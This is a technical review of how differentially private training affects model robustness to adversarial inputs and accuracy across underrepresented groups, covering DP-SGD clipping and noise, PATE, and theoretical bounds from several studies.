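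Curvature in the input and curvature in the weights can even change in opposite directions. In ordinary two-class logistic regression, the largest curvature with respect to the input is p(1 − p)‖θ‖², where p is the probability the model gives to one of the classes. Multiplying the weights by 10 leaves the boundary flat and in the same place, but it makes this curvature 100 times greater for an input on the boundary, while the formula of Hayes and colleagues gives a curvature in the weights that is ten times smaller.

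Tursynbek and colleagues measured curvature in the input and found a hundredfold difference, but part of it may come from larger scores rather than a more curved boundary. That would help explain why the distances differed by only about 15%. A few images could also dominate the result, since Wu and colleagues found two clusters in the input curvature of DP-SGD models as well.

### Has private training finished learning?

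Wu and colleagues name incomplete convergence as one cause of fragility. The 2020 experiments of Tursynbek and colleagues had left this possibility open. Clipping and noise slow training, and a strict privacy budget may force it to stop early. Gradients then remain large, which makes adversarial examples easier to find.

Training for longer may not help. For private logistic regression without an attacker, Hayes and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss that contains the learning rate times the number of dimensions times the variance of the noise. This term does not shrink with more steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.25, the term is about 0.06 in 10 dimensions and 4.9 in 784. Random guessing between two classes gives a loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. It still shows why noise can leave a permanent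 error unless the learning rate falls.

Clipping also becomes less reliable late in training. Watson and colleagues prove that, if every gradient is longer than C, the average clipped gradient has a component of at least C(1 − R/2) in the direction of the true average, where R is the variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of their average. Near a minimum, the average approaches zero while the individual gradients may still differ, so R can become large. Once R exceeds 2, the theorem no longer guarantees any progress in the direction of the true average.

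Another experiment tested whether private training's higher loss came from a bad start, by switching between ordinary and private training partway through 30 passes over CIFAR-10. The private phases used σ = 0.55 and C = 1, for a total ε of about 7 when the whole run was private. Networks that finished with ordinary training reached a similarly low loss whether they had started with ordinary or private training. When a network that had started with ordinary training switched to private training, its loss rose to the level of one trained privately throughout. Private training evidently could not stay at a good solution even when it started from one, so it differs from ordinary training stopped early.

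Incomplete learning also doesn't always reduce robustness. In Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, ordinary models were most robust early on and became more fragile as their clean accuracy improved. Wu and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of ordinary and private networks at an l2 radius of 0.25, without training either to resist noise or attacks. On MNIST, with smoothing noise of τ = 0.25, the private network had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary one (98.1% against 99.1%) but higher certified accuracy (88.3% against 83.6%). On CIFAR-10, where they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, the private model had lower clean accuracy (89.7% against 94.8%) and lower certified accuracy (3.3% against 9.5%).

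## Which groups lose accuracy under private training?

Clipping limits the influence of examples with large gradients, many of which come from groups with little training data. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that private training reduces accuracy more for these groups than for well-represented ones.

Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, define the privacy cost of group k as

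πₖ = accuracy on group k without privacy − expected accuracy on group k with privacy.

The expectation is over the randomness of private training. The gap between groups a and b is the absolute difference between their costs, |πₐ − π_b|.

Suppose that 90% of a hospital's patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. An ordinary model classifies 95% of group A's scans and 90% of group B's correctly, while a private model classifies 93% and 78% correctly. Accuracy falls by 2 points for group A and 12 for group B, so the gap between their losses is 10 points. Overall accuracy falls by only 3 points, from 94.5% to 91.5%, which greatly understates group B's loss. The gap also leaves out any difference in accuracy that existed before private training. If both groups had lost 2 points, the gap would be zero, but the private model would still be 5 points less accurate for group B.

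### Faces, tweets and animals

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained private and ordinary versions of several networks on data in which some groups were much smaller than others:

| Task | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from a photograph | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 60,000 tweets in Standard American English | 1,000 tweets in African-American English |
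| Type of organism in a photograph | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish |

In each case, the private version lost more accuracy on the small group. The same happened with models that predicted people's ages from 60,000 photographs, when accuracy was compared across 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour. The groups on which the ordinary model was least accurate also tended to lose the most accuracy under private training.

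The first two experiments have weaknesses. The darker-skinned faces came from a different collection of photographs, so the groups may have differed in more than skin colour. The 5,000 test images had the same proportion of each group as the training data, so they included only about 83 darker-skinned faces. With so few images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points.

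In the tweet experiment, private training was too slow on the original text, so the researchers added an emoji to 90% of the tweets, using a different one for each combination of sentiment and dialect. A model could classify most tweets by the emoji alone, but it saw each of the African-American English emojis only about 450 times. At both ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, the private models learned the common emojis almost perfectly and did much worse on the rare ones. This is good evidence that private models learn rare signals poorly, but weaker evidence of how a model would handle the dialect itself.

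Size did not explain everything in the nature photographs. Reptiles were also fairly rare, yet both the private and ordinary networks classified them well.

The last experiment used federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The private version clips these updates and adds noise to them. The task was to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. The private model was less accurate than the ordinary model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for users with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for those with the smallest. The smallest vocabularies belonged mostly to people who posted emojis and special symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single "unknown" token. The private model tended to predict very common tokens, so it predicted these posts easily.

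### Learning from 500 eights

To study the causes, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the number of 8s in MNIST's training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. They trained a small convolutional network privately with C = 1 and σ = 0.8, which gave ε = 6.23 for δ = 10⁻⁶. Compared with ordinary training, private training lowered accuracy from 97% to 77% on the 8s and from 99% to 98% on the 2s.

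Clipping alone and noise alone each reduced accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, to 93%. Together they reduced it by 20 points.

Clipping and noise do much more harm together than separately, and the composition of a batch helps explain why. A batch of 256 contains about 28 examples of the digit 2 but only two or three 8s. After clipping, the gradients of the 2s can add up to a length of 28 and those of the 8s to little more than 2, while the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.8. Without noise, the small contribution from the 8s still adds up over many steps. If the gradients aren't clipped, those of the 8s are long enough to make up for the small number of examples; the researchers measured them at over 20.

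With both clipping and noise, the network never finished learning the 8s. Their average gradient before clipping reached a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes through the data. For the common digits, the length fell from 23 to 11.

Changing the settings reduced the accuracy gap only a little. The private network was at least 20 points less accurate on 8s than on 2s at every privacy budget tested. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε, and longer training did not close it. With only 50 examples of the digit 8, the private network could not learn the class at all when ε was below 10.

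### Shorter steps and misdirected steps

Large groups can also lose more accuracy than others. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment by Xu and others in which even overrepresented groups suffered disproportionately if their average gradients were larger. Esipova and colleagues explain such cases by separating two effects of clipping, which shortens the batch gradient and changes its direction.

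Let gₐ be the average gradient of group a, g the ordinary batch gradient and ḡ the batch gradient after clipping. With learning rate η, an ordinary step lowers the group's loss by about η⟨gₐ, g⟩, where the brackets denote the inner product. A clipped step lowers it by about η⟨gₐ, ḡ⟩, so clipping costs the group η⟨gₐ, g − ḡ⟩ at this step. Now let g* be the ordinary gradient shortened to the length of ḡ but with its direction unchanged. The cost of clipping then has two parts:

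η⟨gₐ, g − g*⟩ + η⟨gₐ, g* − ḡ⟩.

The first part is the magnitude error and the second is the direction error, which Esipova and colleagues call gradient misalignment. The full expression also has terms for the curvature of the loss. One of them is the increase in loss from noise, (η²/2)·(σC/B)²·tr(Hₐ), where B is the batch size and tr(Hₐ) is the sum of the group's curvatures in all parameter directions. Noise therefore harms groups more when their loss is more sharply curved.

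Suppose a batch contains nine common examples with gradient (1, 0) and one rare example with gradient (0, 9). Their sum is (9, 9), which points equally in both groups' directions. Clipping each gradient to norm C = 1 changes the sum to (9, 1), which points almost entirely in the common examples' direction. The table shows each group's progress, measured as the inner product of one example's gradient with the sum.

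| Step | Common example | Rare example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, (9, 9) | 9 | 81 |
| Shortened only, (6.4, 6.4) | 6.4 | 57.6 |
| Clipped, (9, 1) | 9 | 9 |

The common examples lose no progress, because the step's new direction makes up for its shorter length. The rare example loses eight-ninths of its progress. Multiplying the learning rate by about 1.4 would restore the step's length but not its direction.

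To compare the two errors, Esipova and colleagues trained two networks without noise on a version of MNIST with few 8s. One took steps in the ordinary direction with the clipped length, and the other used the clipped direction with the ordinary length.

| Error introduced | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The direction error clearly did more harm, especially to the 8s, but the experiment may exaggerate the difference because real clipping would also have shortened the misdirected steps. The experiment also doesn't show how either error compares with noise. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, and adding noise lowered it by another 16, although Esipova and colleagues argue that noise matters less because it has no preferred direction and tends to cancel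 out. The direction error seems to be the main harm from clipping, but much of the total loss occurs only when noise is added.

Results from a variant of DP-SGD that shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor also support misalignment as an explanation for the accuracy gap between groups. The gap narrowed when the variant almost eliminated the direction error, even though the magnitude error increased.

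The accuracy lost to private training varies widely between studies. With ordinary DP-SGD, Esipova and colleagues measured losses of 8.9 points on the 2s and 57.9 points on the 8s. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had earlier measured losses of 1 and 20 points, using the same clipping norm, noise multiplier and number of passes, and a similar share of 8s. The two studies used different networks, and other settings may also have differed.

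On CelebA, the task was to classify the gender of people with and without eyeglasses. Only 12% of the male images and 2% of the female images included glasses. Private training lowered accuracy by 15.7 points for people with glasses and 9.3 points for people without.

### Groups too rare to learn privately

For very rare groups, the privacy guarantee limits accuracy whatever the training method. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) analyses data made up of a few large groups and a huge number of tiny ones. All members of a group have the same label, and that label is unrelated to other groups' labels. A model can therefore learn a tiny group's label only from that group's examples.

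Suppose there are two equally likely labels, δ = 0, and a group appears ℓ times in the training data. Changing the label on all ℓ records changes the correct answer. Sanyal and colleagues define differential privacy by changing one record rather than adding or removing one, so changing all ℓ alters the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(εℓ). A private model cannot give the right answer with high probability in both cases, and its average error on the group must be at least

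1 / (1 + e^(εℓ)).

At ε = 0.1, a group with five examples has an error of at least 38%. At ε = 1, the minimum error is 27% for a group with one example and 0.7% for a group with five. The limit therefore matters mainly when the privacy budget is strict or the group has few examples. Sanyal and colleagues' lemma also allows for δ and more labels, but it covers only groups that appear fewer than about 0.69/ε times, which at ε = 1 excludes every group in the training data.

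Their first theorem shows that for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are data distributions on which a private model has an overall error below 2.5% but an error on the tiny groups at least 50 percentage points higher. The theorem assumes that the model makes no mistakes on groups that appear more than once.

These results show how unequal a private model must be, but not how much of that inequality privacy adds. The more general theorem assumes that each tiny group appears at most once on average in the training data. If the average is exactly one, about 37% of these groups do not appear at all, so an ordinary model would also have to guess their labels.

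Very strict privacy can make accuracy more equal again, because the model becomes inaccurate for everyone. Sanyal and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. As they relaxed the privacy budget, the model first learned the common kinds of image, and the difference in accuracy between groups grew. The difference shrank later, when the model learned the unusual images too.

Their results on CelebA show again that rarity is only part of the explanation. They divided the images into up to 2,048 groups using 11 attributes, such as hair colour. Private training was much less accurate than ordinary training on the small groups. With a different set of 11 attributes, the group sizes were very similar to those in the first set, but the small groups did not lose accuracy in the same way. One possible reason is that a model can classify some rare combinations using features they share with common ones,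 although the theory rules out such sharing.

### When more data helps

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves an upper limit on how much inequality privacy can add. The proof depends on the confidence margin, which is the score a model gives to the correct label minus the highest score it gives to any other. Slightly changing the model's parameters can alter a prediction only if the margin is small. Two models with similar parameters must therefore have similar accuracy on every group, particularly on groups they classify with large margins.

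The second part of the argument limits how far privacy noise moves the parameters. Combining the two gives a bound of the form

change in fairness for group k ≤ constant × χₖ × √p / (nε),

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training records, and χₖ is larger when margins are small. The constant also depends on δ and on the shape of the loss. If everything else stays the same, doubling the amount of data halves the bound.

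For logistic regression at ε = 1, the bound on the change in accuracy parity (the difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy) was 9.75 points on CelebA, which has 182,339 training records, and 0.26 points on folktables, a census dataset with 1,498,050. Folktables has about eight times as much training data and a model with fewer parameters, which together account for a factor of about 17 in the 37-fold difference. Larger margins may explain the rest.

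The proof requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which regularized logistic regression has and neural networks generally do not. The MNIST network of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov has 431,000 parameters and about 55,000 training records. Even if the formula applied to this network and the other factors stayed as they were on CelebA, the bound would exceed 3,000 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

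Mangold and colleagues and Sanyal and colleagues reach such different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how data grow. Mangold and colleagues keep the groups fixed, so each one gains examples as the dataset grows, much as a hospital might collect more scans from a known minority of patients. In Sanyal and colleagues' theory, the number of tiny groups grows with the dataset and each remains as rare as before, much as a hospital might keep seeing new rare diseases. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) takes the more optimistic view that privacy and equal performance across groups are "not inherently at odds".

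### Other measures and better settings

In 2023, de Oliveira and others argued that private training need not increase inequality if researchers choose its settings specifically for private models. Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at ε = 5, comparing groups by accuracy, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR. AUC-ROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC-PR summarizes the trade-off between finding positive examples and avoiding false alarms.

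With settings taken from the best ordinary model, apart from the clipping norm, private training increased the difference between groups in these cases:

| Dataset and groups | Accuracy | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, by sex | Yes | No | No |
| LSAC: bar exam result, by sex | No | No | Yes |
| Compas: re-arrest, by sex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACSEmployment: employment, by difficulty seeing | No | Yes | Yes |
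| CelebA: gender, by eyeglasses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MNIST: digit 8 against digit 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AUC-ROC and accuracy can disagree because AUC-ROC depends only on how a model ranks examples, while accuracy also depends on the score threshold that separates yes from no. If private training lowered every score in one group by the same amount, that group's accuracy could fall while its AUC-ROC stayed the same. De Oliveira's team used AUC-ROC and earlier researchers mostly used accuracy, so their results were not directly comparable.

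Demelius and colleagues then tuned the private models' settings for the best performance, trying up to 384 combinations per dataset. This improved overall accuracy on all six datasets. Private training had widened the accuracy difference between groups on four of them. Tuning removed that increase on Compas, reduced it on Adult, and produced no significant improvement on CelebA or MNIST. Tuning did not improve any fairness measure on ACSEmployment.

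Tuning still helped. Private models with high accuracy generally had smaller differences between groups, and those differences varied less across settings than when the researchers reused settings from ordinary training. Poor settings can therefore widen the differences between groups, but they do not explain all of them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the MNIST learning rate that gave their private model its best accuracy, and accuracy on the rare digit still dropped by 20 points.

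### Private training by vote

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, trains a private model without adding noise to gradients:

1. Divide the sensitive data into separate parts and train an ordinary model, called a teacher, on each.
2. Ask the teachers to vote on the labels of public, unlabelled examples.
3. Add noise to the vote counts and give each example the winning label.
4. Train a new model, the student, on these labelled examples and release only the student.

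Each private record affects only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote on each example. The noise then hides that change.

Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, compared the two methods at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15 on MNIST, with 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of each other digit. PATE was roughly twice as accurate as DP-SGD on the 8s, and its results varied less between runs. Uniyal and colleagues suggest that PATE's teacher models do better because they can learn from rare examples without noise in their gradients, and because combining different teachers cancels some of their individual biases.

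PATE's advantage depends on how many teachers share the data. Results were best with ten teachers, each of which had about 50 examples of the digit 8. With 250 teachers, each had about two, and accuracy on the 8s fell almost to zero. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both PATE and DP-SGD classified fewer than 5% of the 8s correctly. The training data included 2,500 8s, half as many as each of the other digits. PATE also needs public examples to label, which a hospital may not have.

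Another paper with the same short title, *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), studied networks that generate images. Both methods treated rare and common digits unequally, but PATE did so much less. Stronger privacy made the number of generated images more even across classes with DP-SGD and less even with PATE.

*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also finds that the effect depends on the method. Privacy had no visible effect on one simple generator, apparently because the generator's own approximations caused most of the error. Fitting a separate generator to each group generally reduced inequality. Under strict privacy, however, it put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups were unequal in size, possibly because the smaller group had less data to outweigh the noise.

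### Does robustness also fall unequally?

No published study appears to have compared robust accuracy by group in private and ordinary models. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) tested privacy instead, measuring how well an attacker could identify training records from each CIFAR-10 class. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also concerns privacy leakage from subgroups, and notes that researchers have yet to establish the effect of common fairness methods on this leakage.

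Robustness can differ greatly between classes even without private training. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) examined CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples. Under PGD with an l∞ perturbation size of 8/255, one such network misclassified 82.4% of cats and 34.3% of cars. Networks trained without adversarial examples misclassified every attacked image, so an attack of that size would reveal no difference between classes in those networks.

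Xu and Chen's theory attributes unequal accuracy to weak features and privacy noise. Their experiment came closest to providing the missing measurement. They trained private networks on MNIST at ε = 3, with 3,000 images of each digit except 5, and varied the number of 5s.

| Training images of the digit 5 | Clean accuracy on 5s | Accuracy on 5s under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 60% |
| 500 | 93% | 83% |
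| 1,000 | 96% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 97% | 97% |

The attack reduced accuracy by 10 or 11 points when 5s were rare and had no visible effect when they were more common. But the experiment did not include an ordinary network with only 100 examples of a digit, which might also be easier to fool. In a second experiment, on artificial data, more privacy noise increased the loss under attack for some groups and classes.

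Wu and colleagues found that private networks have very large input gradients on a minority of images, but nobody has checked whether those images come mainly from rare groups. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning the settings of private models for accuracy tended to make them more equal across groups. In Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 sweep, however, the settings with the best clean accuracy were among the least robust. If both patterns hold for the same models, tuning for clean accuracy could reduce inequality between groups while making the models less robust.

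## Can one theory explain both weaker robustness and unequal accuracy?

Privacy noise can obscure the features of a rare group and leave random weights for an attacker to exploit. Xu and Chen try to derive both effects from one account of how a small network learns. Their theory centres on the feature-to-noise ratio, the strength of a group's distinguishing feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The theory explains unequal accuracy fairly well, but its account of attacks is much weaker because it only gives an upper bound on the harm an attack can do.

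### Inputs made of a feature and noise

Each artificial input in the theory has two patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. One patch contains a feature that reveals the class, and the other contains random noise with standard deviation σₚ, like the background of a photograph. There are two classes, each with a common feature and a rare one, which makes four groups. The features are all at right angles to each other, so learning one does not help with the others.

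The network has m neurons for each class. Each neuron takes the inner product of its weights with each patch and passes on the result if it is positive. The score for a class is the average over its neurons. DP-SGD trains only the neurons' weights.

Three quantities describe a group:

- The feature-to-noise ratio is F = ‖u‖/σₙ, where ‖u‖ is the length of the group's feature and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. With noise multiplier σ, clipping norm C and batches of B examples, σₙ = σC/B.
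- The clipping factor is Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σₚ√d). It compares C with the approximate length of an input, and a smaller value means heavier clipping.
- The share, γ, is the group's proportion of the training data.

### The bound on clean loss

Xu and Chen prove that, with high probability, a group's test loss after T steps is at most

L₀ · exp(−a·ηΛγ‖u‖²T/m) + b/(√n·γΛ) + c·m/(ΛγF).

Here L₀ is the loss before training, η is the learning rate, n is the number of training records, and a, b and c are constants that the theorem does not specify. (The theorem leaves η out of the exponent, but the proof includes it.)

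The exponential term is the loss that training has yet to remove. It shrinks with every step, but more slowly for groups with weak features or a small share of the data. The term with √n is the ordinary error from limited data. The last term is the privacy error, which more training does not remove. Under a fixed privacy budget, a longer run needs more noise per step, so σₙ and the privacy error both rise with √T.

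Xu and Chen's synthetic experiment shows how the privacy error differs between groups. It uses d = 100 and σₚ = 0.2, so σₚ√d = 2. The last column follows from the formula, with the largest group's value set to 1.

| Group | Feature size | Share of data | Clipping factor | Relative privacy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common | 4 | 44% | C/6 | 1 |
| Class 1, rare | 2 | 22% | C/4 | 2.7 |
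| Class 2, common | 1.5 | 22% | C/3.5 | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare | 0.5 | 11% | C/2.5 | 13.3 |

The privacy error is about 13 times larger for the weakest group than for the strongest, assuming the unknown constant is the same for both. The weakest group's feature is one-eighth as long and its share is a quarter as large. Alone, these differences would make the error 32 times larger, but the group's shorter inputs are clipped less, which reduces the factor to about 13.

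Clipping therefore favours the weakest group here, whereas it did the most harm to the rare digits in the MNIST experiments of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. Those digits' gradients stayed long because the network was still getting many of them wrong. The clipping factor Λ does not account for this, since it depends only on the size of the input.

The bound may also understate the inequality. The last line of the proof contains another privacy term, which equals the published one times σₚ√d/‖u‖, up to constants. The theorem's conditions don't guarantee that this term is negligible, because they require ‖u‖ to be large compared with σₚ but not with σₚ√d. In the synthetic data, the multiplier is 0.5 for the strongest group and 4 for the weakest. If the constants are equal, adding this term raises the ratio between the two groups from 13 to about 44.

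An upper bound alone cannot show that privacy harms anyone, so Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss. Its privacy term is proportional to dσₚ²/(γF²). The noise is as likely to raise the score of the correct class as to lower it, but it still raises the average loss because a lower score adds more to the loss than an equally higher score removes. The privacy term is 256 times larger for the weakest synthetic group than for the strongest. But the lower bound also subtracts an error of order 1/(γ√n), so it is informative only when the privacy term is larger than that error.

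### What an attack adds

For an attack of size r in the lₚ norm, the theorem adds this amount to the upper bound on the loss:

constant × [ηTC/m + η√(Td)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀] × r·d^(1−1/p),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. (The theorem again omits η, which appears in the proof.) The derivation has three steps:

1. An attack changes a neuron's output by at most the length of its weight vector times the length of the perturbation.
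2. The weight vector can be no longer than its initial length plus the distance it has moved. Clipped gradients can move it by an amount proportional to T if they all point the same way. The noise has random directions, so its contribution grows only with √T.
3. The factor d^(1−1/p) converts the attacker's limit into an l2 length. For l2 and l∞ attacks, it is √d times larger than necessary.

The argument that privacy makes attacks worse depends entirely on the noise part of this expression. That part grows in proportion to √T if the noise per step stays the same. Under a fixed privacy budget, σₙ also grows in proportion to √T, so the noise part grows in proportion to T.

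The largest part of the bound may not come from privacy noise. In the MNIST set-up of Tursynbek and colleagues, the noise part would be only about 3% as large as the part from clipped gradients (350 against 11,700, before scaling by the learning rate), so removing the noise would hardly change the bound. However, the gradient part is a worst case, so the noise may well matter more in practice.

There is no matching lower bound for attacks, so the theorem is consistent with private networks being either more vulnerable than ordinary ones or equally robust. It also gives no bound for ordinary training, which doesn't limit each gradient to C.

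The feature-to-noise ratio does not appear in the attack term either, so it affects the loss under attack only through the clean loss. The attack term doesn't depend on the length of a group's feature or the group's share of the data, so it is the same for every group. A group with weak features starts closer to the decision boundary, so the attack could still flip more of its predictions, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

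The attack term fits the evidence on step size. Since σₙ = σC/B, both of its parts that depend on training are proportional to ηC, the product of learning rate and clipping norm that mattered so much in Bu and Zhang's experiments. But C cancels out of the privacy error on clean inputs, because it multiplies both σₙ and Λ. The bounds therefore allow two equally private networks to have similar privacy error on clean images and very different robustness. Boenisch and colleagues had found such differences in robustness when they varied C.

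### How realistic are the assumptions?

The proofs assume that the loss on every test example stays above some fixed s > 0 throughout training. If s = 0.1, the network can never be more than about 90% confident in a correct answer. This is a much stronger condition than a loss above zero. Xu and Chen call it mild because a randomly perturbed network is unlikely to reach a loss of exactly zero, which is true but supports only the weaker condition. The assumption cannot strictly hold on their own data, since a Gaussian noise patch is occasionally large enough to make the network almost certain of the right answer. The argument might still work if the assumption allowed rare exceptions.

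The batch size must also be at least a fixed fraction of the training set. The synthetic runs used batches of 128 from 450 examples, or 28%. The MNIST runs used batches of 256, or about 0.4% of the full training set. Any positive fraction satisfies the condition, but the unknown constants may get worse as the fraction shrinks.

Another condition requires the privacy noise σₙ to be no larger than the data noise σₚ, and the features to be much larger than both. To illustrate a sudden fall in accuracy, Xu and Chen simulated two equal classes with σₚ = 0.02 and raised σₙ as high as 4, so the theorem covers only the part of the simulation with σₙ at or below 0.02. Accuracy barely changed until σₙ reached a certain level relative to the feature size, then dropped sharply. This is plausible, because a prediction changes only when one class's score overtakes the other's.

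### Synthetic groups and padded images

In the experiment with the four synthetic groups, Xu and Chen trained a network of 64 neurons for 20 passes and averaged the results over three runs. Test loss generally rose with the noise, and the gaps between the groups widened. Groups with larger features had lower loss. These results agree with the bounds, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of feature size and group share because the two rise together across most of the groups.

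They also attacked these networks using PGD with r = 0.02. The loss under attack rose with the noise for some groups and classes, but so did the clean loss. These results would show that noise makes the attack itself more harmful only if the difference between attacked and clean loss also grew.

Xu and Chen used the padding test at ε = 3 to check the theory on real images. They treated the object as the feature and the background as noise, so more padding should lower the feature-to-noise ratio.

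| Padding ratio | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% | 58% | 3% |
| 26% | 97% | 89% | 54% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 51% | 1% |
| 62% | 94% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| 75% | 86% | 1% | 46% | 0% |

On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by 11 points and accuracy under attack falls by 94. The theory predicts the direction of both changes, but there are no results for an ordinary network to compare with, so the changes may have little to do with privacy.

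Padding could also harm private networks in a way the theory does not describe. The border of a padded digit is black in every training image, so it may act like the useless directions in the earlier linear example, where training does not correct the noise in the weights. Attacking only the border in both a private and an ordinary LeNet would test this explanation.

Xu and Chen also compared MNIST digits that a private network classified correctly with digits it misclassified, and more of the misclassified digits were poorly written. This fits their prediction that privacy harms unusual examples within a class. But ordinary networks also tend to misclassify poorly written digits, and Xu and Chen again did not include an ordinary network for comparison.

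### Fragility without privacy noise

There is also a theoretical reason to want that comparison. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that plain gradient descent, with no clipping or noise, can produce fragile two-layer networks. Their data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, and the cluster centres are at right angles and have length √d.

Gradient descent makes each neuron learn roughly the average of the centres in a class, instead of one centre. Suppose a classifier's weight vector is the sum of the k cluster centres, with a minus sign for those in the other class. An input at one centre gets a score of d, and the weight vector has length √(kd), so the input's distance to the boundary is d/√(kd) = √(d/k). A network with a separate neuron for each cluster could withstand changes on the order of √d. With 100 clusters, a change about one tenth as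 large is therefore enough to fool the network that averages, up to constants.

A theory of how privacy affects robustness has to show harm beyond this. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy*, though only for private training of the last layer. They start from neural collapse, a pattern in which a well-trained network maps all the images of a class to nearly the same list of p features. They ask how far features can deviate from this pattern before the amount of private data needed depends on p.

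The limit per feature is on the order of 1/√p for random changes to the features at test time and 1/p for adversarial changes. With 1,000 features, these are about 0.03 and 0.001. The limits differ because, as in the linear example, random changes mostly cancel across the noisy weights, while an attacker's changes add up.

This mechanism is more specific than the one in Xu and Chen's attack bound. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that private fine-tuning is less robust than ordinary fine-tuning, though their attacker changes features, not pixels. Bu and Zhang also trained only a last layer privately and found settings in which it was at least as robust as an ordinary one. The two results can both be right because the noise left in the weights depends on the step size.

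### Rare examples that a network has to memorize

Xu and Chen's explanation of unequal accuracy has more support, partly from work that builds on their model. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the noise patch contain patterns specific to each class. A network can then classify an input using either the clear feature that most examples of the class share or noise patterns it memorized from individual training examples. Unusual examples with weak features depend on memorization.

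Their bounds suggest that private training interferes with memorization in particular. Clipping shrinks the updates that store a pattern, and privacy noise disturbs the match between the weights and the pattern. This disturbance grows roughly with √d for memorized patterns, whereas for a clear feature it depends on the feature's length. In ordinary training, examples with more distinctive patterns can be easier to classify, but with enough privacy noise this advantage disappears from the bound.

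Like Xu and Chen's analysis, the theory assumes that the network never fits any example too well and that batches are a fixed fraction of the data. Its claim that rare examples suffer more rests on comparing two upper bounds, but the true errors may be ordered differently. It also defines rare examples by how well their noise matches the weights of an ordinary network. Examples chosen this way will usually suit any other network less well, whether or not it was trained privately.

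The experiments are more convincing because they include ordinary networks. On synthetic data with five classes and d = 1,000, the match between weights and noise patterns fell sharply under private training and became negative, while the match with the clear features fell less. Private networks were almost as accurate as ordinary ones when the features were strong. When the features were weak, only ordinary networks could still do well by memorizing patterns.

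For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. The ranking did not use a trained network, which avoids the problem with the theoretical definition. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least unusual images, but private networks, at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, were much less accurate on the most unusual ones. Xu and Chen's handwriting comparison lacked this kind of control. Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not include attacks, so they support only the part of the theory about accuracy.

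### Can privacy noise help a network learn?

Two other theories use nearly the same data, but their results conflict on the effect of noise. In both, the data has a single feature that is positive in one class and negative in the other. Both results depend on the signal-to-noise ratio S, which is the length of the feature divided by the typical length of the noise patch. S is a property of the data, whereas Xu and Chen's ratio involves the privacy noise.

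Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* that private training needs a higher S than ordinary training. They analyse gradient descent with noise but no clipping, in a network whose neurons raise their positive input to a power q greater than 2. Ordinary training learns the feature if S^q·n is large enough. Private training also needs S·n·ε to be large enough.

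Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the additional requirement for private training is met whenever the ordinary one is. Ding and colleagues assume that ε is at least 1/√n. If S^q·n is at least 1, then S is at least n^(−1/q), so S·n·ε is at least n^(1/2 − 1/q), which is greater than 1.

Their simulation is better evidence. At S = 0.6, private training with ε = 5 or ε = 1 learned the feature much as ordinary training did. With S unchanged and ε = 0.2, private training no longer learned the feature more strongly than it memorized noise. Raising S to 3 at the same ε let it learn the feature again. When S was only 0.2, both ordinary and private training memorized noise.

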